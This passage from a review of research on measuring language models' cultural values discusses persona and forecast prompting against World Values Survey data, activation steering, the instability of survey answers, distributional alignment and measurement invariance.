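| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
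| United States | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Models told in English to reply as an Indian person gave answers much closer to those of Americans than to those of Indians. They matched Indian respondents better when told to reply as an Arab person (0.57). Only the Arab persona reliably moved the models away from their usual position, and the match with Egyptians was still moderate.

The models' answers usually fitted the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan best, whichever country the prompt named. Japanese respondents' answers to these questions are close to those of respondents in the other three countries. The Chinese and French models showed the same pattern as the American ones.

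The choice of questions probably makes this pull look stronger. Ten of the 23 are about whether things like abortion, divorce and casual sex are justifiable. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté picked those ten because answers to them vary so much between countries, and models tend to answer them permissively. But the pull also appears on other questions. About 98% of the models' answers put the environment before economic growth, compared with 28–66% of people, depending on the country. In Egypt, 82% of respondents included religious faith among the qualities children should learn at home, while the models did so in 31% of their answers for Egypt.

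The models captured differences between countries better than they matched any single country's answers. For each question, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also measured how well the models' answers correlated with people's answers across countries. English prompts that named a nationality had the highest average correlation on the WVS questions, at 0.44. Prompts in the local language averaged 0.38 with a nationality and 0.23 without one. The importance of religion was one of the easiest questions for the models. On whether various acts are justifiable, the models often correctly identified the countries at the extremes, but the gap between their highest and lowest countries was generally only a quarter to half as large as the gap in people's answers.

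Language therefore changes the answers about as much as nationality does, but much of that change has little to do with differences between people. Prompting with a nationality can produce caricatures. When asked about an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

### Better language skills

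*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether this problem goes away as models become more fluent. It covered three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The researchers asked each model to imagine a survey of random people on a topic and write down the replies, rather than give its own opinion. The prompt didn't say where the people lived. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each reply as for or against. If seven out of ten replies in Danish were in favour, the researchers compared that 70% with the share of real Danes in favour.

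Among the Gemma models, those with higher scores on language benchmarks also matched the local population better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. In Danish and Portuguese there was no clear relationship, and in Dutch the more capable models did worse. Each family had only three models, so one odd model can reverse a trend, and the Dutch result in particular is weak evidence. Fluency clearly wasn't enough for a close match, since even the best models reached only about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

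A model's consistency when asked about the same topic again predicted its alignment better than its language ability did. This makes sense, because a model whose simulated Danes are 70% in favour of something one time and 30% the next can't reliably match any real population.

The lean towards the United States also varied by language. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion. In Danish, three were closer to American than to local opinion, and in Portuguese none were. American, Danish and Dutch opinions are fairly similar, so a small change in the models' answers can change which country's opinion they are closer to.

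### Asking for a forecast

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, repeated the comparison with newer models in July 2026 and added a way of asking that turned out to matter. They put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, covering 13 countries and seven languages. They used four prompts:

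- the question in the local language, with no country mentioned
- the same question after the user says "I am from Egypt", or another country
- an instruction to answer as if the model were from Egypt
- "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

Wedgwood and colleagues used each model's answer in English, with no country mentioned, as the baseline. They measured how far each prompt moved the answer from that baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much closer it brought the answer to those of people interviewed in the same language, and in the same country if the prompt named one. The table shows the size of the move, with the gain in closeness in brackets. A negative gain means that the answer moved away from people's answers.

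| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.137 (−0.005) | 0.105 (−0.010) | 0.128 (0.012) | 0.128 (−0.034) |
| User's country | 0.166 (0.007) | 0.150 (0.018) | 0.168 (0.038) | 0.169 (−0.007) |
| Persona | 0.193 (0.031) | 0.192 (0.019) | 0.216 (0.059) | 0.216 (0.020) |
| Forecast | 0.261 (0.073) | 0.209 (0.019) | 0.238 (0.075) | 0.255 (0.034) |

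Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the four models and tied with the persona prompt for Claude. GPT-5.4 gained more from the forecast than from the persona in all 13 countries, so it evidently contains more information about what Egyptians believe, for example, than it uses when asked to answer as one. In ordinary use, people are more likely to say where they are from than to ask for a forecast, but telling the models the user's country brought little gain.

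The gains in accuracy look small compared with how far the models moved on the map. With the forecast prompt, GPT-5.4's average distance from the human answers fell from 0.343 to 0.270, a drop of roughly a fifth. No model could have reached zero, because each gave a single answer to each question and the researchers compared it with the full distribution of people's answers. If 60% of a population says yes and 40% says no, the best possible single answer is still 0.4 away. Some of the remaining distance therefore comes from disagreement among people, but the figures don't show how much.

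Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 is also doubtful, because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecast questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Gemini refused most often in Arabic.

Forecasts helped most for countries far from the models' starting point. Three of the models gained most on Jordan, and gains were also large for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained between 0.010 and 0.025, and Qwen got worse. India's large gain is compatible with its poor result in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, because a model that starts far from a country can improve a lot and still end up far away.

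All four models improved clearly on religion and science but had much more trouble with trust in institutions, corruption and democracy. GPT-5.4 correctly placed the Arab countries well above the world average for religiosity, and China, Canada and Britain well below. But it greatly overestimated Indians' trust in their institutions and missed the very high trust that Chinese respondents report in theirs. It also overestimated Argentinians' and Colombians' optimism about science.

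Wedgwood and colleagues tested three models built for particular languages: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None made better forecasts than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Jais's Arabic forecasts were slightly further from people's answers than its starting point (−0.022), while GPT-5.4's gain for the same countries was 0.114. The three models are much smaller, so these results are weak evidence of how well a large model trained mainly on Arabic could do.

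### Changing the model's internal activations

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) moved models on the map by intervening in their internal calculations rather than relying on a prompt. They used three small downloadable models (Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3), each with three or four billion parameters, and targeted Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

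Dang and colleagues began by replacing the survey questions with dilemmas, because direct questions worked badly. When given a detailed description of the person to play, Llama refused to answer 30% of the questions, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or a 6 out of 10. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write dilemmas about family, work and the law, and kept 600. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days that staff can choose for themselves, and the model must support the plan (A) or oppose it (B). The researchers measured the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A and B, so even a model that would have refused in words gets a score.

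To steer the model, they made use of its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes from the text and passes to the next. The procedure has three steps:

1. Feed the model a dilemma followed by the secular choice, and record the activations. Do the same with the traditional choice.
2. Subtract the second list from the first, and average the differences over many dilemmas. The result, *v*, is a direction that runs from traditional to secular.
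3. When the model faces a new dilemma, add a multiple of *v* to its activations in four selected layers: new activations = old activations + α × *v*.

A positive α makes the model's choices more secular, and a negative one makes them more traditional. Raising α above about 0.6 has little further effect. The researchers used some of the dilemmas to choose the α that brought the model closest to the target country, then tested it on others.

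Naming the country in the prompt had almost no effect, with a statistically reliable improvement in only one of 12 combinations of model and country. Steering worked much better when combined with a detailed profile of an invented citizen. Qwen's distance from India fell from 3.59 to 3.48 when the prompt named the country, to 2.40 with the profile, and to 0.63 with profile and steering together. Llama's distance fell only from 2.45 to 1.86 with both. General ability declined somewhat. In the worst case, Gemma's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 61% to 53%.

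The two axes were hard to separate. Steering a model by one unit along one axis also moved it by 0.7 to 0.8 units along the other. Countries' positions on the two axes are also correlated, at 0.47, so the models may have learned a real pattern. But the overlap makes it difficult to steer a model to the position of a country that is highly secular and scores low on self-expression.

The profiles state the country's average answers to the ten questions behind the map, so using them is partly circular, as it was with Greco and colleagues' personas. Some descriptions are also strange. The invented Mexican is "Not at all happy" and the Dane is "Not very happy", although people in both countries usually report being happy. Someone seems to have read the scale backwards.

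All this depends on whether the dilemmas measure the same values as the survey. Two people and Claude Opus 4.7 checked the 300 test dilemmas for relevance, neutrality and realism, and accepted 296 by majority vote. Then 65 Vietnamese volunteers answered the ten survey questions and 30 of the dilemmas, three for each question. If the dilemmas and the survey measure the same values, someone who says God is very important should also tend to choose the religious option.

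The correlation was 0.65 for God and 0.58 for respect for authority. Six of the ten questions had a statistically significant relationship with their dilemmas in at least one of two tests. One of the six was trust, but its correlation was negative (−0.30), which is hard to count as support. The other four, happiness, petitions, national pride and post-materialism, showed no reliable relationship. Some of their dilemmas test something slightly different from the question. The happiness dilemmas, for example, present a choice between happiness and duty.

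The failures are mostly on the horizontal axis, where only the question about homosexuality clearly passed. Four of the five questions behind the vertical axis passed, so there is reasonable evidence that when a steered model moves up or down, it follows something that people's survey answers also reflect. Movement to the left or right is much harder to interpret, at least until someone repeats the check with more people and outside Vietnam.

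### The case for the map

The map's defenders can point to several practical advantages. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The samples are meant to represent whole adult populations, unlike Hofstede's samples of IBM employees. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used both questionnaires, but they could compare models' overall profiles with those of countries only on the WVS questions, because the constants needed for Hofstede's dimensions are unknown. The survey is also repeated, so the target can be updated when a population's values change, and researchers reported in September 2026 that models place countries near their latest surveyed position.

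Using the same map also lets researchers check independent studies against each other. Tao and colleagues, Greco and colleagues, and Dang and colleagues tested different models with different prompts. When they asked the survey questions directly, the models' answers fell in or near the same secular, self-expressive corner of the map. Any one of these results could be an accident of wording, especially since Khan and colleagues found that prompted models can answer erratically, but it is much less likely that all of them are. The ten public questions therefore give developers a quick and fairly dependable test of whether a model has a strong lean, and roughly in which direction.

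They are less useful for judging whether an attempt to correct the lean has worked. Religion counts twice on the map, and models' answers about religion are the easiest to shift by naming a country in the prompt. The map leaves out confidence in courts, elections and governments, where Wedgwood and colleagues found some of the largest errors. A model could therefore move much closer to India on the map and still be badly wrong about how far Indians trust their institutions.

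## Testing whether a model's survey answers are stable

Placing a model on a map assumes that it would land in roughly the same place if the researcher had asked the questions slightly differently. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They argue that research on cultural alignment depends on three assumptions:

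- Stability: a model's alignment stays about the same when the researcher changes the form of a question but not its meaning.
- Extrapolability: a model that matches a culture on a few issues will generally match it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer from the perspective of a particular culture.

They conclude that none of the three holds in general, but the experiments behind this conclusion vary a good deal in strength.

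### Changing the form of the question

For the main stability test, Khan and colleagues used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. All 180 have a four-point scale and answers from people in 15 countries. The researchers reversed the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important" in a question about religion, for example. They also varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its exact words.

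All answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where one step on the original scale equals 1/3. The standard deviation of the differences between countries was 0.114, and changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. An average shift of 0.114 is equivalent to moving about a third of the answers one step in the same direction. A researcher who finds a model slightly closer to Turkey than to Russia may therefore only be seeing the effect of option order.

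The comparison is slightly unfair because country averages can differ by tiny amounts, while a model that gives a single answer can't change it by less than a third on any question. A fairer benchmark would be how much people's answers change when an interviewer reverses the options. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the design of a rating scale also influences people, but they did not measure how much it does on these questions.

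Their second test looked for values in decisions rather than in stated opinions. They took cover letters from a dataset of applications for technology jobs and had GPT-4o write two versions of each, at opposite ends of one of Hofstede's dimensions (for example, one individualist in tone and one collectivist). They used 100 letters for each dimension, which made 600 pairs. The models rated the letters, and the researchers changed the procedure in four ways. The table shows how far each change shifted the models' preferences, on a scale from −1 to 1.

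| Change | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Dimensions with a reliable effect (p < 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating two letters together or one at a time | 0.025 (power distance) | 0.168 (indulgence) | 3 of 6 |
| Scale of four, five or six points | 0.031 (masculinity) | 0.088 (indulgence) | 4 of 6 |
| Role of hiring manager, career coach or job applicant | 0.064 (indulgence) | 0.367 (long-term orientation) | 3 of 6 |
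| Asking for reasons or not | 0.015 (power distance) | 0.770 (long-term orientation) | 3 of 6 |

Some of these changes can reasonably affect a model's answers. Asking for reasons can lead a model to a more considered judgement. The hiring manager prompt describes an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which the other two prompts do not mention. Such a manager has a good reason to prefer an applicant who thinks long-term, and the role affected long-term orientation the most. The length of the scale should not affect the answers, but it had only small effects.

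### Predicting one dimension from another

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models complete the VSM 2013 as people from 65 countries, with each model covering 13 of them. They then used an algorithm to group countries with similar scores on all six dimensions. They repeated this with every subset of the dimensions and checked how well each grouping agreed with the original.

The measure of agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which is based on whether two groupings treat each pair of countries the same way. If the first grouping puts Chile and Peru together and the second separates them, that pair counts as a disagreement. The index is corrected for chance, so 0 means that the groupings agree no more than random ones would, and 1 means that they are identical.

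With only a few dimensions, the index was close to chance. It rose above 0.8 with more dimensions, which is partly automatic because the larger subsets contain most of the data behind the full grouping. The published scores of real countries showed the same pattern, but agreed with the full grouping slightly less than the models' scores did.

This failure therefore has more to do with Hofstede's dimensions than with language models, and it doesn't show that models are less coherent than people. If individualism predicted the other five dimensions, there would be little reason to have six. The result still shows that testing a model on individualism alone is not enough to call it aligned with Japan.

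### Distance from real populations

To test steerability, the researchers prompted the models to answer the same 180 questions for each of the 15 countries. One prompt told the model to imagine being a person from the country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answer. The other came from DSPy, a program that used half of the questions to search for the most effective instructions and examples.

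Khan and colleagues treated each full set of answers as a point and measured the distances between points. The average distance between a model and a human population was 6.14 times the average distance between two human populations with the first prompt, and 1.94 times with the second, optimised prompt. Someone who wants to know how Nigerians answer would therefore do better to look up another country's answers in the dataset than to ask a model to play a Nigerian. The ratio was above 1 for every model, although the lowest with the optimised prompt was only 1.38.

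The 6.14 is suspiciously high. If two countries typically differ by about 0.114 on a question, 6.14 times that is 0.70. A model that picked randomly among the four options would be only about 0.37 away from a country whose average is in the middle of the scale. Either the first prompt made the models much worse than guessing, or the two figures are not on the same basis.

The ratio of 1.94 is easier to believe, but part of it probably comes from comparing single answers with divided populations, as in Wedgwood and colleagues' study. If a population splits 60–40 between two neighbouring options, the closest single answer is 0.13 from the average, which is more than the typical difference between countries. The ratio is good evidence that the prompted models were a poor substitute for survey data, but weaker evidence that they captured nothing about how countries differ.

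### Adding a "no preference" option

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below those in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking came from making the model choose between two outcomes each time, so they asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of the 11 countries in the earlier study. The model again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, but when a five-point scale included "no preference", it chose that answer every time.

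This is a strong reason not to read the forced ranking as GPT-4o's considered view of what lives are worth. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o treats everyone equally, because its training would encourage a "no preference" answer anyway, and a forced choice might reveal a weak tendency that matters when a decision is unavoidable. Forced choice may also affect the stability test. None of the 180 questions had a neutral option, so some of the unstable answers may come from models that had no settled view but had to pick an answer.

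### Letting the model use its own words

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, went further and removed the options altogether. They told five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to answer as a married, highly educated 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to each model in four ways:

- with the survey's own options
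- with the options or the scale reversed
- as a statement, such as "Abortion is always justifiable", with an instruction to take a clear stance
- as the same statement, with an invitation to express itself freely

GPT-4o then converted the written answers into points on the survey's scale. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these conversions and found about 96% of them accurate.

Kabir and colleagues report that models usually match a country's people better when they can answer in their own words. The advantage is fairly small and uneven when their five models' scores for English prompts are averaged. A score of 100 would be a perfect match, and near misses earn partial credit.

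| Country | Survey's options | Options reversed | Clear stance | Free expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 71 | 60 | 72 |
| Bangladesh | 73 | 73 | 78 | 72 |
| United States | 59 | 55 | 69 | 67 |
| All three | 67 | 66 | 69 | 70 |

Most of the gain comes from the United States. Individual models varied far more than the averages. DeepSeek-R1's match with Germany fell from 89 with the survey's options to 62 with a clear stance, while Llama 3.3's match with the United States rose from 47 to 78. With only ten questions, changing one or two answers has a large effect. The Bengali comparison is weak evidence because the published figures for three of the four methods repeat the English figures from the neighbouring column, apparently through a copying error.

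About 5–7% of the written answers for Germany and the United States didn't fit any point on the scale, mostly those about God and abortion. For example, the model might say that a person's relationship with God is private. Kabir and colleagues think these answers accurately reflect secular societies, since there were none for Bangladesh or the Philippines. But Germans give interviewers a number when asked about God. A chatbot's usual caution about religion could also explain these answers, though not why there were none for Bangladesh.

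*Break the Checkbox* therefore supports Khan and colleagues on stability as much as it challenges them. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) gives clearer evidence that forcing an answer contributes to instability, although it tested factual accuracy rather than values. Small changes to the prompt affected models' answers when they could write only one token (a word or part of a word). The effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant when the models could write freely.

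### Asking for the whole distribution

Another reply is that researchers should not ask a model for a single answer, but can ask it what percentage of a population would choose each option and compare its estimates with the survey results.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use a biased coin to show why it can be better to ask a model for a distribution of answers than to measure the probability it gives to each answer. They told a model how likely the coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate one flip. The probability that the model gave to writing "H" was often far from the figure in the prompt, even though the model had the right information. The model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

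The same happened when they asked models about the opinions of American groups and of people in other countries. They measured the error as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the human one. GPT-4's error was 0.55 when they used its next-token probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote out 30 individual answers, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. Dividing the answers evenly among the options, which requires no knowledge of the group, gave an error of 0.36.

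Newer models show a similar pattern. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the profiles of real respondents from 63 countries and asked it 16 WVS questions. They measured how far the distribution of the model's pooled answers was from people's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximum difference). The gap was 0.274 when the model gave single answers and 0.037 when it gave probabilities.

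In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) also checked whether stated percentages are stable. They used 144 WVS questions, 66 countries and regions, and models up to GPT-5. They shuffled the answer options, cut the number of examples in the prompt and changed the percentages in those examples. After each change, they correlated the countries' new alignment scores with the original ones. The correlations ranged from 0.966 to 0.998, and GPT-5's were all about 0.997 or higher.

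This does not refute the charge of instability, because it tests the order of the countries rather than individual answers. Each country's score is an average over 144 questions, so a model could change many answers while the order stayed almost the same. Some countries are also easier to match than others, regardless of what the model knows about them.

The alignment score is 1 minus the average distance answers would have to move along the scale, as a share of the scale's length. Suppose 40% of a country's people say that religion is very important, 30% rather important, 20% not very important and 10% not at all important.

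| Model's answer | Average move needed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "very important" | 1 step out of 3 | 0.67 |
| 25% for each option | 0.5 steps out of 3 | 0.83 |

The second model scores higher than the first, even though it has no information about the country and the first correctly predicts the most common answer. A model that always spreads its percentages widely will score well on countries where people disagree a lot, whatever the wording.

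*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, reports a real case of this. OLMo 3.1, a downloadable model whose training data contained almost no Mongolian text, matched Mongolians' answers more closely than it matched those from 64 of the other 65 countries and regions. Mongolians' answers divide almost evenly among the options, and the percentages the model gave were also fairly even.

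### Holding values and predicting answers

A model, like a pollster, can predict that most Egyptians will rate God as very important in their lives without treating God as important in its own advice. A model holds a value, in the sense that matters for its conduct, if it consistently favours that value in its answers and decisions, however the matter comes up. Asking for percentages tests whether a model can predict how people would answer, while the cover letters come closer to testing whether it holds a value itself.

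Liu and colleagues asked three models to answer as a typical respondent from a country and, separately, to estimate what percentage of people there would choose each option. On 37% of the WVS questions, the model's most likely single answer was not the option it gave the highest percentage. For example, a model might estimate that "rather important" is the most common answer in a country but choose "very important" when answering as someone from there. When the prompts named no country, the mismatch occurred on 32% to 44% of questions, depending on the model.

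The stated percentages were no better overall than the single answers at identifying a country's most common answer. Their advantage was almost entirely in showing how much people disagree. Liu and colleagues suggest combining the two:

combined distribution = *w* × single-answer probabilities + (1 − *w*) × stated percentages

The weight *w* is chosen so that the option with the highest percentage is usually the one the model would choose. Over six models and three sets of survey questions, this raised the agreement between the two from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the error against human answers from 28.8% to 33.8%. With the combined distribution, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth for OLMo. The combined distribution describes the model more accurately but does not make it more consistent.

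Khan and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the high correlations. A company estimating public opinion in Kenya can ask the model for percentages and largely ignore its single answers. The percentages are of little use for predicting what a company's chatbot will tell a Kenyan user about caring for elderly parents, because the user will get one piece of advice.

### The method, the model and newer models

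Some of the instability remains even when the question doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues ran the same queries five times at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves little room for randomness. The models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the subjective queries, but were highly consistent on mathematics. The inconsistency probably means that two or more answers were almost equally likely, so even a little randomness could change which one the model gave.

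Reordering the answer options can change a model's answers much more than rewording the instructions. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on value questions, including the WVS, and on factual ones. For each type of change, they calculated how often a model gave its most common answer. When they reworded the instructions, models gave that answer 89% of the time on value questions and 94% on factual ones. When they reordered the options, the figures were 33% and 49%.

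The 49% figure is strange, because a model that can answer a school science question should pick the right option wherever it is in the list. The scoring may have compared the letters of the options rather than their contents, which would exaggerate the effect of order. The rewording results don't have this problem, and they suggest that models respond fairly consistently to the meaning of a value question.

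Option order can reverse a study's conclusion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports an experiment with models trained on different mixtures of opinionated texts. Reversing the options usually reversed the apparent effect of the mixture on the models' agreement. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking each question in every order and averaging the answers. But if a model always picks the first option, the average falls in the middle of the scale and looks like a moderate opinion, so researchers also need to report how often the answer changed.

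More capable models may be less sensitive to layout and more sensitive to the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries, for example on which has cooler people or a higher life expectancy. The models chose in five contexts: with no context given, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The researchers compared every pair of contexts on six such questions, for 60 comparisons per model. The choices differed significantly in 15 comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and in 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These differences were far larger than those from rewording the prompt.

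Trhlik and colleagues also tested models on the kind of trade-off Mazeika and colleagues had studied, using 50 outcomes. The models' preferences stayed in broadly the same order across contexts, but the exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

This sensitivity is not necessarily a fault, since a good writer would also make different choices for a Reddit post and a school essay. It does limit what a questionnaire can establish about a model's values. Shuffling the answer options removes much of the effect of their order, but it can't show how the model will choose when a user asks it to write a news article.

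## Whether the questionnaires measure the same thing in every country

A researcher who finds that a model is closer to Swedes than to Egyptians assumes that a given answer means the same thing in both countries. Psychologists say that a questionnaire has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the same way in every group being compared. They can test much of this statistically, and the questionnaires used in research on cultural alignment often fail the stricter tests.

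### From a value to an answer

Nobody can observe a value directly, so researchers have to infer it from answers. The usual tests assume that each answer depends on the underlying value as follows:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose underlying value is zero. The error covers everything else that affects a person's answer, such as a passing mood, and averages about zero in a large sample.

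Suppose people in two countries rate, from 1 to 6, how much they resemble someone who keeps family customs. Both populations value tradition equally, averaging 3 on the underlying scale, and the loading is 0.8 in both. But the intercept is 2.0 in country A and 2.5 in country B, perhaps because the translation makes the description sound more flattering in B.

country A: 2.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4

country B: 2.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.9

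Country B scores half a point higher on tradition than country A, although its people value tradition no more than people in A do. But in both countries, a person whose underlying value is one unit higher gives an answer 0.8 higher. A researcher can therefore compare how steeply the importance people give to tradition rises with age in A and B, but can't tell from the averages which country is more traditional.

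Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance:

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | Only whether the values have the same general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How a value relates to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

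Researchers test for invariance by fitting the equations to all the countries at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts vary between countries, then force the loadings to be equal, and finally the intercepts as well. If a restriction makes the equations fit the answers clearly worse, invariance fails at that level. Many researchers settle for partial invariance, which requires at least two questions per value to work the same way in every country.

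A questionnaire may fail to measure the same thing in every country because people in some countries agree more readily with whatever an interviewer reads out. *Clusters of cultures* (van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen, 2016) cites evidence that this habit is stronger in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. The tests can miss it, because a habit that raises every answer by the same amount looks like a stronger value. Subtracting each respondent's average answer, as researchers usually do with Schwartz's questionnaires, largely removes the effect of such a habit, but it doesn't correct the error from one badly translated portrait.

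Comparing a model with people one question at a time avoids scales whose questions don't belong together, but not this problem. With only one question, a researcher can't separate the intercept from the value, because there are no other questions to check it against.

### Schwartz's values in European surveys

The European Social Survey has included the PVQ-21 since it began in 2002, which makes it the best-studied case. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) summarises the earlier tests. Researchers could distinguish only seven values, after merging some neighbouring ones. These seven had metric but not scalar invariance across countries, so researchers can use the survey to study how values relate to political views in different countries, but they have no firm basis for ranking countries by their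 average values.

Comparisons over time within one country are safer, because the earlier tests did find scalar invariance for such comparisons. A change in Germany's score from one round to the next is easier to interpret than a difference between Germany's score and Portugal's.

Part of the problem is that the questionnaire is short. It has three portraits for universalism but only two for each of the other values, so even partial invariance for those values requires both portraits to work in every country. The 40-item version did better in a comparison of Poland and Germany, where it reached scalar invariance for every value except stimulation. But that comparison covered only two neighbouring countries, and a longer questionnaire passes the test more easily because it offers more chances of finding two portraits that work.

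Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, tested whether universalism scores were comparable, using 173,071 respondents from 15 countries and six rounds of the survey. The three portraits that measure universalism describe someone who wants everyone to be treated equally, someone who listens to people who are different, and someone who cares for nature. The researchers treated each country in each round as a separate group, making 90 in all. By the usual test, average universalism could be compared in only 37 of them.

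The usual test requires loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal across groups. A newer, Bayesian version lets them differ slightly, as long as the differences average zero and mostly stay within a range the researcher sets in advance. With this approximate test, Zercher and colleagues could compare 73 of the 90 groups.

Cieciuch and colleagues, who include Schwartz, used the same approach on the 19-value version of the theory. Their data came from eight countries, with 201 to 547 volunteers in each, most of them women. Ten of the 19 values had scalar invariance under the exact test, and all 19 did under the approximate test.

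How much this helps depends on how large a difference counts as slight. Early simulations suggested that a variance of 0.01 or even 0.05 was harmless. If the intercepts are in scale points, a variance of 0.05 means a standard deviation of 0.22, so differences of up to about 0.44 would be unremarkable. That is nearly the gap that made country B look more traditional than country A, although such differences partly cancel out over several questions. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, which also introduces these methods, cites later simulations in which ranking groups accurately required a variance of 0.005 to 0.01. It also cites methodologists who argue that failures of invariance often leave the ranking of countries unchanged. A failed test therefore casts doubt on a comparison of averages without proving it wrong.

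In the most recent overview, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026) reviewed 233 publications and rated the PVQ-21 as one of the better instruments. They report partial scalar invariance for all of Schwartz's four broad groups of values except openness to change, but this result comes from a single study of China, Germany and Russia. The 40-item version reached only partial metric invariance across 14 countries. Because almost no instrument in the review had full scalar invariance, Sheppard and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences in cultures' average scores.

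A claim that a model's benevolence score is closer to Portugal's than to Sweden's is such a conclusion. The evidence better supports comparisons of the broad groups of values, but it comes mostly from Europe. For a model meant to serve users in Kenya or Bangladesh, a researcher would first have to test the questionnaire there.

### The dispute over the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey covers far more varied countries, and its indices combine questions on quite different subjects. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) tested its value indices and concluded that they were not comparable across much of the world. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls an earlier attempt with Hermann Dülmer in which the countries differed so much that the calculation never reached a solution.

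Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, argued that the tests set the wrong standard, without trying to show that their own indices pass them. Their example was Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines support for people's voice in public affairs, personal autonomy, gender equality and sexual freedom. They conceded that such an index can completely lack coherence among individuals, but they judged it by whether its country averages relate to outside facts as the theory predicts. They reported that emancipative values are strongly linked to how democratic countries are in practice.

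Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015) report in *Emancipating Sexuality* that support for sexual freedom correlates with the other three components at only 0.23 to 0.33 among individuals, but at 0.59 to 0.73 among countries.

Welzel attributes this to averaging, which removes random error from individual answers. He made the point in a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, and added a principle he calls compositional substitutability. Two countries might reach the same total, one mainly through support for gender equality and the other through support for free speech. If that total is associated with the same outcomes in both countries, Welzel treats the scores as equivalent.

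Averaging removes the error in the equation, but not differences in the intercept. If everyone in a country tends to agree with statements, or reads a mistranslated question in the same way, the average of a million answers will be as distorted as the average of a thousand.

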